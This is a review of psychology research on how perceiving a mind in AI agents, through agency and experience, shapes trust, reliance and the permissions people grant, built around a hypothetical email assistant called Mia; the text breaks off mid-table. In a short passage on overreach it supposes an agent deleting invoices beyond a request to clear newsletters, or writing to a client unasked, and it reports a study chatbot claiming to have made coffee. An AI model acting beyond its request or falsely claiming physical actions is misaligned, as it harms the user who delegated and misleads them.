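# How perceived mindedness shapes what permissions people delegate to AI agents

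## What does it mean to see a mind in an AI agent and to give it permission?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching files, sending messages, booking travel, and changing or removing data. It needs access to do these things, and somebody has to decide how much to give it. The people who decide often talk about the agent as if it thought, wanted or felt things. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Whether mind perception changes how much access people give an agent is a narrower question than whether it changes how much they like or trust it, and researchers have studied it less directly. Most experiments in the area measure trust or advice-taking.

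Suppose a user connects an assistant named Mia to a work email account. Mia's messages use the word "I" and include small jokes and questions about the weekend. On a settings screen, the user must choose which of four permissions to grant: reading mail, drafting replies, sending them, and deleting messages. The name, the "I" and the jokes are humanlike cues, features that invite people to attribute human characteristics to something that isn't human. They also help form a persona, the stable character that an agent presents through its name, tone, backstory and manner. None of this affects how often the assistant picks the wrong recipient, but the user may still take it into account. Understanding how requires knowing what people attribute to an agent when they attribute a mind to it.

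### How people sort minds

The standard account of mind perception comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online study in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and had the respondent compare all 78 possible pairs of characters. For example, respondents judged whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. They completed 2,399 surveys, covering 18 capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more or which deserved punishment.

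They then averaged the answers and looked at which capacities rose and fell together across characters. If characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, the two ratings probably reflect something in common. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies a few underlying scores behind many correlated ones, they found two factors. Eleven capacities, headed by hunger, fear and pain, went with a factor that the researchers named experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The other seven, headed by self-control, morality and memory, went with agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and control oneself. Together the factors explained 97% of the variance in the ratings, with 88% for experience and 8% for agency.

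Ordinary adults were rated high on both agency and experience. God was rated high on agency and low on experience, and the baby had the opposite profile. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) describes the robot, Kismet, as low in experience and moderate in agency. The text that Gray and colleagues showed respondents included humanlike cues that could have raised Kismet's ratings, such as the pronoun "his" and mentions of facial expressions and "vocal babbles". Later studies of AI systems also mostly find higher ratings for agency than for experience, according to the literature review in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025).

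The two dimensions go with different moral judgements. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and only 0.22 with its experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. So people tend to hold a thing responsible if they think it can make decisions, and are reluctant to harm it if they think it can feel. None of the six judgements concerned trust or access to anyone's letters. Agency might matter more than experience for permissions, since people would want planning and self-control in anybody handling their mail, but a rating of agency records how capable something seems rather than how many errors it makes.

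Some of the most familiar words about minds also relate about equally to both dimensions. Consciousness had a factor loading, which measures how strongly a capacity is associated with a factor, of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Thought had loadings of 0.68 and 0.73. Someone's agreement that Mia "thinks" therefore tells a researcher little about which kind of mind they see in Mia.

*Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the number of dimensions "genuinely unsettled". Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object to the method of the 2007 survey. It had each respondent compare many characters on one capacity, which shows how people tell beings apart but not necessarily how they think mental capacities fit together. Weisman and her colleagues instead had each participant rate a single character on 40 capacities, except in one study where participants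 rated a beetle and a robot side by side. Most of the other studies also used a beetle or a robot. The capacities always formed three clusters, and the researchers called these body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (guilt, pride, telling right from wrong, self-restraint) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices, working toward a goal). When they went back to comparing characters, they found experience and agency again.

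This disagreement matters for the email case. The 2007 account groups planning and self-control under agency, while Weisman and colleagues place goal pursuit with the mind and self-restraint with the heart. On their account, a user could be impressed by how well Mia pursues a goal, such as an empty inbox, and still have no particular view of its self-restraint, which the user would want to know about before turning on deletion.

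Some evidence suggests that people perceive mind along a single dimension. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022), 270 psychology students across four studies each rated all the entities in their study, 40 or more including Google and Siri, on every capacity. One scale, running from no mind to a highly developed mind, explained 80 to 85% of the variance. This conflicts with the 2007 result less than it seems to, because experience explained much of the variance there. The students also rated only a handful of capacities, and Tzelios and colleagues grant that a longer list might change the structure. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* compares its own factors with earlier ones and notes that some divide between bodily feeling and thinking keeps appearing under different names. For AI, the two-dimension version seems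 the most useful, because machines are the entities to which people most readily attribute some thinking but no feeling.

### "Intelligence", "autonomy" and "sentience"

Many later studies use other terms, which match the earlier ones only approximately. Sentience is the easiest to match. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, define it as the capacity to sense and feel, which is roughly the same as experience.

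Autonomy, in the sense of a capacity to self-govern, is close to agency, but engineers also call a program autonomous if it runs all night without supervision, even if it has nothing a psychologist would call self-control. Experimenters often combine the two senses. To make a supercomputer seem high in agency, Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, described it as able to "independently execute actions" and as having self-control and the capacity to plan. People who reacted to that description could have been reacting to any of these traits.

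In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. People saw the AI as more sentient when it was described as autonomous, and describing it as sentient had an even larger effect on how autonomous it seemed. The experiments measured perceptions, moral concern, threat and policy views, but not how much access people would give the AI.

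The best evidence on intelligence comes from a Japanese survey. In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 people to rate seven targets on both the 2007 capacities and pairs of opposed adjectives such as cold and warm. The adjectives produced an "emotion" score that correlated at 0.80 with experience and an "intelligence" score that correlated at 0.75 with agency. Robots and supercomputers scored above adult humans on agency. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese respondents may credit artificial things with more agency than Westerners do. They may be right, but another possible explanation is in their loadings. Hunger and pain counted negatively towards the agency score, so machines could score higher partly because respondents thought they felt neither.

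### Believing in a mind, or only behaving as if

Mind perception applies to babies and dogs as well as to software. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, including a mind, to something that is not human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, trace it to three causes. The first is that knowledge about people comes to mind easily and seems to apply, as it does when a program chats in the first person. The second is the wish to understand and predict. If Mia archives a message for no visible reason, the user can quickly explain it as "it thought this was spam" and use that to predict what it will do next time. The third is the desire for company, which should make people who lack social connection more likely to see humanity in things.

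The evidence that loneliness leads people to anthropomorphise has weakened. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, tested 885 people in the United States and found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. They did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets seemed harder to control, which fits the idea that people anthropomorphise things to predict them. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns gadgets. If it also held for AI agents, an erratic assistant would seem more minded than a dependable one, but erratic behaviour is a poor reason to give an assistant more access.

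People can also treat a machine socially without believing it has a mind, an idea known as the "computers are social actors" account. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which, they argue, people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, a desktop computer gave participants a short lesson and a test, then displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants rated its performance 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one in another room. They were apparently being polite to the computer that had taught them. The program avoided the word "I" and used no pictures or voices, so very little about it invited anthropomorphism.

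That experiment had ten people in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and got 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar's explanation is that people extend social habits to new technology and drop them as it becomes familiar. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume the two computers share data, and so be polite to both. Language models are newer and give far more social cues than a 1990s desktop, so *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will hold for them, which is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

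A user who thanks Mia does not necessarily believe that Mia has a mind. One user might turn on Mia's permission to send because Mia seems to have good judgement, and another because refusing a friendly request feels rude. Their settings would be identical. Explaining how the software works might change the first user's decision, but it would probably do little to change the second user's, because that decision never depended on trusting Mia's judgement.

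### Trust, reliance, delegation and permission

Trust, reliance, permission and delegation also need to be distinguished, because studies often measure one and people then draw conclusions about another. Trust is a person's expectation that an agent will do what they want when its mistakes could harm them. Reliance is acting on that expectation, for instance by taking the agent's advice or leaving its work unchecked. Permission is authority for an agent to use particular data or take particular kinds of action. Delegation is giving an agent a task together with some of the authority needed to do it.

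A change in trust, delegation or permission need not change the others. A user may come to trust Mia's drafts completely and still send every message by hand because their employer requires it. Another user may have real doubts about the drafts but send them unread when rushing to finish work on a Friday evening. A user can also delegate a whole correspondence with a client while permitting the assistant only to write drafts. And permission can outlast the task it was for, as when a user connects the assistant for one business trip and forgets to remove its access for months.

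In a trust game reported in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) gave participants some money and let them send any part of it to a bot. The amount sent tripled, and the bot could then return some or none of it. Oudah and colleagues treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. In the terms used here it is reliance, because the participants acted and stood to lose by it, and that makes it better evidence than a questionnaire. Giving an agent access to an email account is still a different kind of decision. Participants decided once and could lose only the money they had been given, while email access continues until someone withdraws it, and the worst outcome is hard to state in advance.

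### What a permission consists of

"Access to email" is really a bundle of separate choices, and a settings screen may show the user only one or two of them.

| Dimension | What it settles | A narrow choice for Mia | A wide choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What the agent may see | Messages in one folder | The whole mailbox and address book |
| Action type | What it may do | Draft | Read, draft, send and delete |
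| Scope | How far an action may reach | Replies to colleagues, ten a day | Any recipient, any number |
| Duration | How long the authority lasts | Until Friday | Until the user withdraws it |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the result | Moving messages to a recoverable bin | Erasing them for good |
| Approval | Whether a person confirms each step | The user confirms every message | No confirmation |

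The risk of letting an agent read, draft, send or delete depends on the other dimensions of the permission as well as on the action itself. Sending a message can be more serious than deleting one, because the user can restore a deleted message from a recoverable bin, but nobody can reliably recall a message once a client has opened it. Reading seems harmless on its own, but an agent that can both read everything and write to anyone can pass private material to outsiders. Requiring the user's approval can offset much of this risk as long as the user pays attention. Attention tends to decline as someone answers many permission requests, an effect known as approval fatigue, so a user who checks and confirms every message on Monday may be confirming them unread by Thursday.

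An agent's access matches its reliability when, for each kind of action, its errors are rare and minor enough that letting it act does more good than harm. Each kind of action has to be judged separately, because a hundred good drafts are weak evidence that an agent is reliable at deleting things. Suppose one in fifty of Mia's replies contains a serious mistake. If the user reads each draft, correcting a mistake takes a minute. If Mia sends fifty replies a day without review, about one message a day reaches somebody with a serious mistake in it. Only the permission to draft is easy to defend, although the software and its error rate are the same in both cases.

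Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability at the task. Excess access is permission beyond what that reliability and the harm from errors justify. A user can have well-calibrated trust and still give excess access, for example because a single switch covers both reading and sending. A user can also give too little access, and keep doing by hand work that the agent would have handled well.

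Overreach is an action by the agent outside what the user asked for. If the user asks Mia to clear out old newsletters and it also deletes invoices, the agent has overreached, even if its deletion permission covered both. The wider its access, the more it could have deleted.

An experiment could test whether perceived mind affects permission by giving two groups of users the same email software with the same record of errors. For one group, the software would be named Mia and make jokes, while the other group would see a plain "mail assistant". If more people in the Mia group let the software send email, reliability couldn't explain the difference. To attribute the difference to mind perception, the experimenters would also have to measure how much mind each group saw in the software, since politeness alone could produce the same settings.

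## How much mind do people see in AI systems, and what makes them see more?

People generally see some agency in AI systems and very little experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, a preregistered study published in spring 2025, makes the widest comparison. In it, 975 US adults rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, ranging from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of the 26 and answered four questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. The other two, about pain and pleasure, measured experience.

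The AIs' average agency ratings ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The AIs' experience ratings were lower and closer together, from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, compared with 97 for a human. ChatGPT was near the middle of the AIs on agency, and its experience ratings did not differ reliably from those of a rock or a hard drive.

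AgentGPT is the only system on the list that much resembles today's software agents. Its two-sentence description said that it carries out tasks autonomously by breaking instructions into subtasks. Participants rated its agency slightly above ChatGPT's and about equal to a chicken's, and its experience no higher than ChatGPT's. Several of the 26 entities were unfamiliar to participants, so these ratings probably reflect the description more than any use of the program.

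The agency score also averages planning with self-control, two capacities that Weisman and colleagues place in different clusters. A system that scored 60 for planning and 10 for self-control would get 35, the same as one that scored 35 for both.

The same participants judged how wrong it would be for each entity to harm someone and how much responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored 55 on these questions, level with a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored lower than most of the other AIs despite having the highest perceived agency. Across the AIs, perceived agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variation in these scores. The researchers suggest that people also consider how much damage a system could do. If so, people probably consider it when granting permissions too.

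### Have the ratings risen since?

AI systems have become far more capable since then, but newer ratings show no clear rise. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) surveyed US adults without specialist knowledge in November 2024 and a new group in August 2025. Both groups rated language models on ten mental capacities, using a seven-point scale. The average for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, fell from 5.6 to 5.2, while the average for capacities the researchers call emotional stayed at about 2.2. The two surveys screened participants differently, which may account for some of the fall.

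The label "emotional" is misleading because most of the five capacities in that group (free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness) sound more like agency than feeling. So people readily agreed that a language model can reason but mostly denied that it has intentions. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports something similar. Of the abilities its respondents rated, current AI agents scored lowest on acting with purpose and intent, and respondents split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and neutrality on that item. Most respondents were thinking of chatbots. Among those who said they had dealt with a socially intelligent agent, 97% named a chatbot.

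Surveys differ widely on how many people think ChatGPT is conscious or sentient, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, only 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% thought that some AI was. "Some degree" is a low bar, since even a plate averaged nearly 4 out of 100 for experience in the 26-entity study. The majority finding is therefore compatible with most people thinking ChatGPT is barely conscious.

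### Descriptions that raise the ratings

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a short video can change these beliefs. In the 2024 study, they randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three videos, each about five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained what they are useful for, and the companion video described them as potential social partners with intentions. Participants then rated 40 capacities from 1 to 7.

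The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and ratings of emotional capacities to 2.2, compared with 1.6. Ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness stayed close to 1 in every group. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings below those of people who had watched no video. Messages like these seem to raise perceived mind more easily than they reduce it.

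Perceiving more mind in the models did not lead people to trust them more. Participants who saw the companion video rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the tool group. The tool video described what the models do well, which gave people a reason for trust unrelated to minds.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 study also measured reliance. After watching the same videos, 604 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Their answers matched Theta's about 75% of the time, with no reliable difference between the videos. The machine video did make people more careful about Theta's self-contradictory answers. They went along with 57% of those, compared with 62% across all groups. These results show that a message can change how much mind people see without much changing what they do, but the task was taking advice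 on trivia, and nobody gave Theta access to anything.

Pauketat and colleagues got much larger effects with written descriptions of a fictional assistant, Corion, that does calculations and searches for information. In the first experiment, one group read that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. For example, it switched itself on when a cool breeze blew in and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The other group read that Corion can do none of this. The second experiment varied sentience in the same way, so Corion either took intense pleasure in the breeze or felt nothing. In the last two experiments, all participants read about both traits, and the descriptions covered all four combinations of having or lacking each one.

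The table shows how much each trait spilled over to the other, measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience |
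|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: one trait described | 254 and 256 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| 3: both traits described | 741 | about 0.45 | about 0.26 |
| 4: both described, without the labels | 1,451 | about 0.43 | about 0.24 |

Much of the spillover in the first two experiments seems to come from people guessing what the text left out. When they knew only that Corion had feelings, they guessed that it was also autonomous. When the text said whether it was autonomous, the spillover was much smaller but did not disappear. Describing Corion as sentient always raised perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised perceived sentience.

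Pauketat and colleagues explain this asymmetry by what people take the two words to mean. In a pilot study, participants ranked the capacities that belong to each. For autonomy they chose a fairly compact set, including free will, independence, self-control and making one's own choices. Sentience centred on feelings but also included self-awareness, humanlike intelligence, being alive and, like autonomy, free will. If people understand the words this way, reading that Corion is sentient also tells them something about its autonomy, while reading that it is autonomous tells them less about whether it feels. It is easy to picture a machine that runs by itself and feels nothing, such as a Roomba, but much harder to picture a sentient machine with no autonomy.

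The autonomy text changed perceived autonomy by 3.20 standard deviations, while the sentience text changed perceived sentience by slightly less, 2.91. A stronger sentience text therefore doesn't explain the result.

These effects are probably far larger than any a real product could produce, because they compare emphatic claims with emphatic denials, and no company tells customers that its assistant "cannot turn themselves on ever". If the direction of the effects still carries over to products, an email assistant that writes "I'm so happy to help" could seem more self-directed as well as more able to feel. It is less clear whether people would give it more access. In three experiments, describing Corion as autonomous also made people rate AI in general as somewhat more harmful (*d* = 0.28 in the first), which would give them a reason to withhold permissions.

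Descriptions may also matter less once people use the system. Banks and Li recruited 46 people at fairs, shops and other public places to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion built with the Replika app. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion" and half that it had neither. Between the start and the end, the two groups' ratings of Jackie's experience diverged by 0.43 standard deviations and their ratings of its agency by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real effect.

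Banks and Li measured companionability, meaning how suitable Jackie seemed as a companion. People who had read the minded description could more easily imagine feeling in step with Jackie, but were no more likely to think that it could inspire or improve them. People who already credited AI with experience before the study tended to expect to feel in step with Jackie, and those who credited it with agency expected to benefit from the exchange. Expecting to benefit is closer to a reason for delegating a task than feeling in step is, although Jackie had no tasks to do.

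### How a chatbot comes to have "a mind of its own"

Some cues, such as a name or a voice, can act before a conversation has really started. Others build up over weeks, and *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives the best account of these. In the summer of 2025, 22 adults with an average age of 24 chatted with a bot called Day for an average of 26 days, then went through their transcripts with a researcher. One participant said that Day "has a mind of its own."

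Apparent initiative contributed most to this impression. The researchers had given Day two conversational strategies. In one, it kept pursuing a subject even when the person tried to deflect it, and in the other, it was supposed to "get bored" and change the subject. Half the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One said it had a mind of its own because it had told her it was more curious about something else, whereas ChatGPT simply agreed with her while she spiralled.

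Memory had a similar effect. Before each session, a second language model read the whole chat history and wrote a profile of the user, a list of memories and some goals for the conversation. Participants didn't know this and noticed only that Day asked how yesterday had gone. Six of them described its memory as a sign of agency, though one found it unsettling because no friend would remember so much. Fluency also helped, and fifteen people appreciated how Day matched their tone.

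Emotional language changed how some people behaved. One participant felt she had hurt Day's feelings and needed to make up for it, and another felt guilty and stopped teasing it. People also interpreted Day's refusals as its own boundaries, although Yun and colleagues think the refusals may have come from the model provider's safety measures.

Some humanlike touches had the opposite effect. Five participants objected when Day claimed to have done something physical, such as making coffee, and eight found Day fake when it kept returning to the same topics. A claim that users know is false seems to remind them that they are talking to a program.

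At the end, the researchers showed participants the profiles, strategies and goals. All 22 then saw their conversations differently, yet many kept saying that Day "wanted" depth or "decided" to move on, so such language is weak evidence of what someone believes about a machine.

This study comes closer to permission than the experiments do, because participants decided for a month what to tell Day. Eight deliberately withheld things for privacy. One said she worried about the internet judging her, not the AI. This caution was sensible, because the researchers had told everyone that other people might read the chats, and it had nothing to do with how much mind Day seemed to have. Twelve people relied on Day enough to act on its suggestions, such as meditating or visiting a bookshop, but very little was at stake.

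The study cannot show how much each cue contributed, because it had no comparison group and the researchers had instructed Day to present itself as human. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes better evidence on fluency, an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its responses to three short prompts. But seeing a system's output can also lower ratings. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion or tool video gave lower cognitive ratings if they had already worked through Theta's answers, half of which were wrong and half of which contradicted themselves. This suggests that people lower their opinion of a system's thinking when its work is visibly poor, which is encouraging for calibrated trust.

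### Who sees more mind?

Lonelier people do not seem to see more mind in chatbots. The main longitudinal test, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among those who chatted, loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with later anthropomorphism (0.03). This agrees with the larger null result from Xiao and colleagues. Loneliness also hardly affected the link between mind perception and companionability in Banks and Li's study.

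Wanting company at the time predicted anthropomorphism much better than loneliness did. On the first day, Guingrich and Graziano asked people how much they wanted or needed company, support and someone to talk to "right now". The answers correlated at 0.40 with how much people anthropomorphised Replika over the three weeks. There was no such link for the word games. Loneliness and wanting to talk on a given day don't always go together. The other consistent predictors were attitudes to AI, including whether people already believed that AI has agency. These results came from an exploratory analysis of 29 possible predictors in fewer than 80 people, so they need confirming.

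Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent ChatGPT users attributed more conscious experience to it than less frequent users did. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an argument for a feedback loop in which mindlike output prompts people to anthropomorphise, which leads them to see still more mind in the output. A correlation can't establish that loop, because people who see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy it more and therefore use it more. If the loop were strong, average ratings should also have risen as use spread, but the cognitive ratings that Chen and colleagues collected fell.

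Results from companion apps such as Replika may not apply to people who use an assistant for tasks like handling invoices. Participants in the 26-entity study rated Replika slightly higher than ChatGPT on experience but about the same on agency, so a companion persona may not make a system seem any better at planning. Companionship is also a minority use. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support and fewer for companionship, while 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work.

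### From chatbots to agents with access

Apart from brief descriptions of agents such as AgentGPT, these studies concern systems that talk. An agent working inside someone's accounts gives different evidence of a mind, because it may say very little and the user may learn what it did from an empty inbox or a new calendar entry. Nobody in these studies rated an agent after watching it do such work, so it is unclear whether competent, silent action makes an agent seem more minded than friendly chat does.

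Initiative is the cue most likely to work differently in an agent that can act for the user. When Day changed the subject, the worst result was an annoying conversation. If Mia, the email assistant, wrote to a client without being asked, the user might well conclude that it had a mind of its own and, for that reason, switch off its permission to send. Another user might be impressed and let it handle more clients. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would have to record both how much mind people see in an agent and what they allow it to do after it has acted on its own initiative.

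## Which earns trust, a mind that seems to think or one that seems to feel?

Two users can both see a mind in an email assistant and still disagree about what to let it do, perhaps because they see different kinds of mind. One may be struck by how well the assistant plans, and the other by how much it seems to care. Under their "specificity of mind" hypothesis, Oudah and colleagues argue that these impressions lead to different behaviour. They predicted that people would be more generous to a bot that seems to feel, and would place more trust in one that seems to plan and control itself.

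Oudah and colleagues reason that a gift only benefits a receiver that can appreciate it, so a giver should care about the receiver's experience. Someone who hands over money hoping to get more back depends on what the receiver decides to do, and so should care about its agency. The 2007 mind survey found a similar split, with punishment related to agency and reluctance to harm related to experience, but it collected opinions, whereas Oudah and colleagues had people part with money.

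### Giving money and entrusting it

In the dictator game, a participant receives some money and chooses how much, if any, to give to a bot. The bot returns nothing, so the researchers treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. In the trust game, the amount sent triples and the bot may return some of it. A participant who sends $1 to a bot that splits the money evenly gets $1.50 back, while one who expects the bot to keep everything has no financial reason to send any.

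Oudah and colleagues varied how much mind the bots seemed to have by making six pictures of a robot's face, ranging from obviously mechanical to fully human, with an eerie face partway along. In late 2021, 730 people played both games with six bots, one for each picture. They knew they were playing with robots, and afterwards they rated the agency and experience of each face.

People gave larger gifts to faces with higher experience ratings and, in the trust game, entrusted more money to faces with higher agency ratings. Across the pictures, average experience explained 91% of the variation in gifts, and average agency explained 65% of the variation in money entrusted. These percentages are less impressive than they look because each regression had only six data points, one per picture, and averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the disagreement between individuals.

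The faces also differed in how pleasant people found them, which correlated at 0.90 with average perceived agency, so participants may have entrusted more to the robots that looked nicer. The eerie face is the most informative of the six because it seemed more able to feel than the face before it but slightly less able to plan. Participants entrusted less money to it, as the hypothesis predicts, but they also gave it less in the dictator game. The hypothesis does not predict that second result, but an unpleasant face would explain it.

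Oudah and colleagues acknowledge that looks could be responsible, and in March 2024 they ran a third study, with 150 new people, that varied the robots' descriptions instead. Participants read that the robot could or could not feel pain, and that it could or could not plan actions and exercise self-control, in all four combinations. People gave more to robots described as able to feel, and entrusted more to robots described as able to plan and control themselves. Each effect held whether or not the robot was described as having the other ability. The study used two of the faces, one fairly mechanical and one fairly human, and the choice of face made no detectable difference.

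This is the best causal evidence that agency and experience affect behaviour differently, because the experimenters chose each robot's description. But the study is small, and the researchers preregistered only the earlier ones. The agency description also bears directly on the game. A robot that can't plan or control itself seems less likely to return money, so a participant could reasonably send it less without thinking about minds at all. Participants evidently took planning as a good sign, although a robot that can plan could also plan to keep everything.

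A larger experiment suggests that they don't always act on it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some played with other people and some with language-model agents that had a selfish, fair or fully cooperative persona. Players exchanged messages before each round, and the main outcome was how often people cooperated.

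People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other humans, even though they rated the agents lower on experience. Of the traits people rated, an agent's perceived intelligence best predicted cooperation with it. Both results fit the idea that thinking matters more than feeling. But people cooperated less with the fully cooperative agents than with humans, even though they rated those agents higher on agency and trustworthiness. Some apparently thought they could exploit a partner that would always cooperate. How people behave towards an agent therefore depends on what they stand to gain, as well as on whether they believe it is capable and well-meaning.

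### Taking advice from ChatGPT

The main risk in the trust game is that the bot will keep the money. The user of an email assistant usually worries more about mistakes, and taking advice involves a more similar risk. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, studied advice-taking in 410 US adults in July and August 2024. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

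The advice contradicted participants' first answers 39% of the time, and they switched in 58% of those cases. The switching rate measures reliance. Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states from 1 to 100, either before or after the questions. Ten of these states, including planning, deciding, memory and reasoning, formed an "intelligence" score, which is close to agency but leaves out self-control. The other ten, including fear, guilt and happiness, formed an experience score.

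The switching rate was 0.31 percentage points higher for each extra point people gave ChatGPT on intelligence, and 1.04 percentage points lower for each extra point they gave it on experience. So a person who rated ChatGPT's intelligence ten points higher would be expected to switch in about three more of every hundred disagreements.

The two figures are not directly comparable, although the one for experience is more than three times as large. Intelligence ratings averaged 59, with a standard deviation of 25, while experience ratings averaged 12, with a standard deviation of 19, so a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. In the statistical model, the effect of each rating also depended on the other, so the −1.04 probably describes people who saw almost no intelligence in ChatGPT, and few did. Its margin of error runs from −2.04 to −0.04. When the researchers analysed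 each decision to switch separately, the two effects were about equal in size, at 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience.

Participants had also rated how conscious ChatGPT was, and 57% gave it at least some possibility of consciousness. Those who gave higher ratings did not take more advice. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one, but they were inconclusive about a weak negative link. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that consciousness combines thinking and feeling, whose opposite effects may cancel out. This fits the 2007 survey, in which consciousness was associated about equally with agency and experience.

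People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, but people may not act on the trust they report. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy than human ones but made similar donations after advice from either.

All these links are correlations, because nobody varied how much intelligence or experience participants saw. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an AI with emotions may seem volatile or biased, which would make its answers to factual questions less convincing. The link may also reflect other differences between people who see feelings in ChatGPT and people who don't. For example, frequent users of companion apps rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice, but the study can't show whether one caused the other.

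ChatGPT's advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers, so they gained nothing by following it. The quality of the advice seemed to make no difference, since participants who happened to receive better advice neither rated ChatGPT as more intelligent nor switched more often. Participants switched slightly more in the second half of the task than in the first.

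Beliefs about ChatGPT's intelligence predicted reliance, but its accuracy did not, which is a bad sign for calibrated trust. Participants had little chance to do better, though, because nobody told them which answers were correct, and a person unsure whether Colombia has more people than Germany can't easily tell good advice from bad. Users of an email assistant are often in a similar position, because they may never learn that it sent a message to the wrong person.

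In both studies, people relied more on something that seemed to think. Seeming to feel had no clear effect on how much money people entrusted in one study, but was associated with taking less advice in the other. If the links Colombatto and colleagues found between advice-taking and each kind of rating are causal, they could offset each other, so a persona that makes an agent seem both cleverer and more emotional might not change reliance. That could be why the companion video used by Chen and colleagues raised both kinds of rating without making people follow the system's answers more, although the result would be the same if neither rating affected reliance.

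### Machines seem surer than people

People also judge how sure an agent is of its decisions. In humans, confidence is a useful though imperfect sign of being right, so an agent that seems confident may win trust that it hasn't earned. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on these judgments. In most of them, participants watched a person and an artificial agent make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The same procedure generated both agents' choices, so neither performed better.

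| How the artificial agent appeared | Task | Participants | Perceived confidence of the artificial agent | Perceived confidence of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a robot, behaviour modelled on people | Find the pattern | 113 | 54 | 46 |
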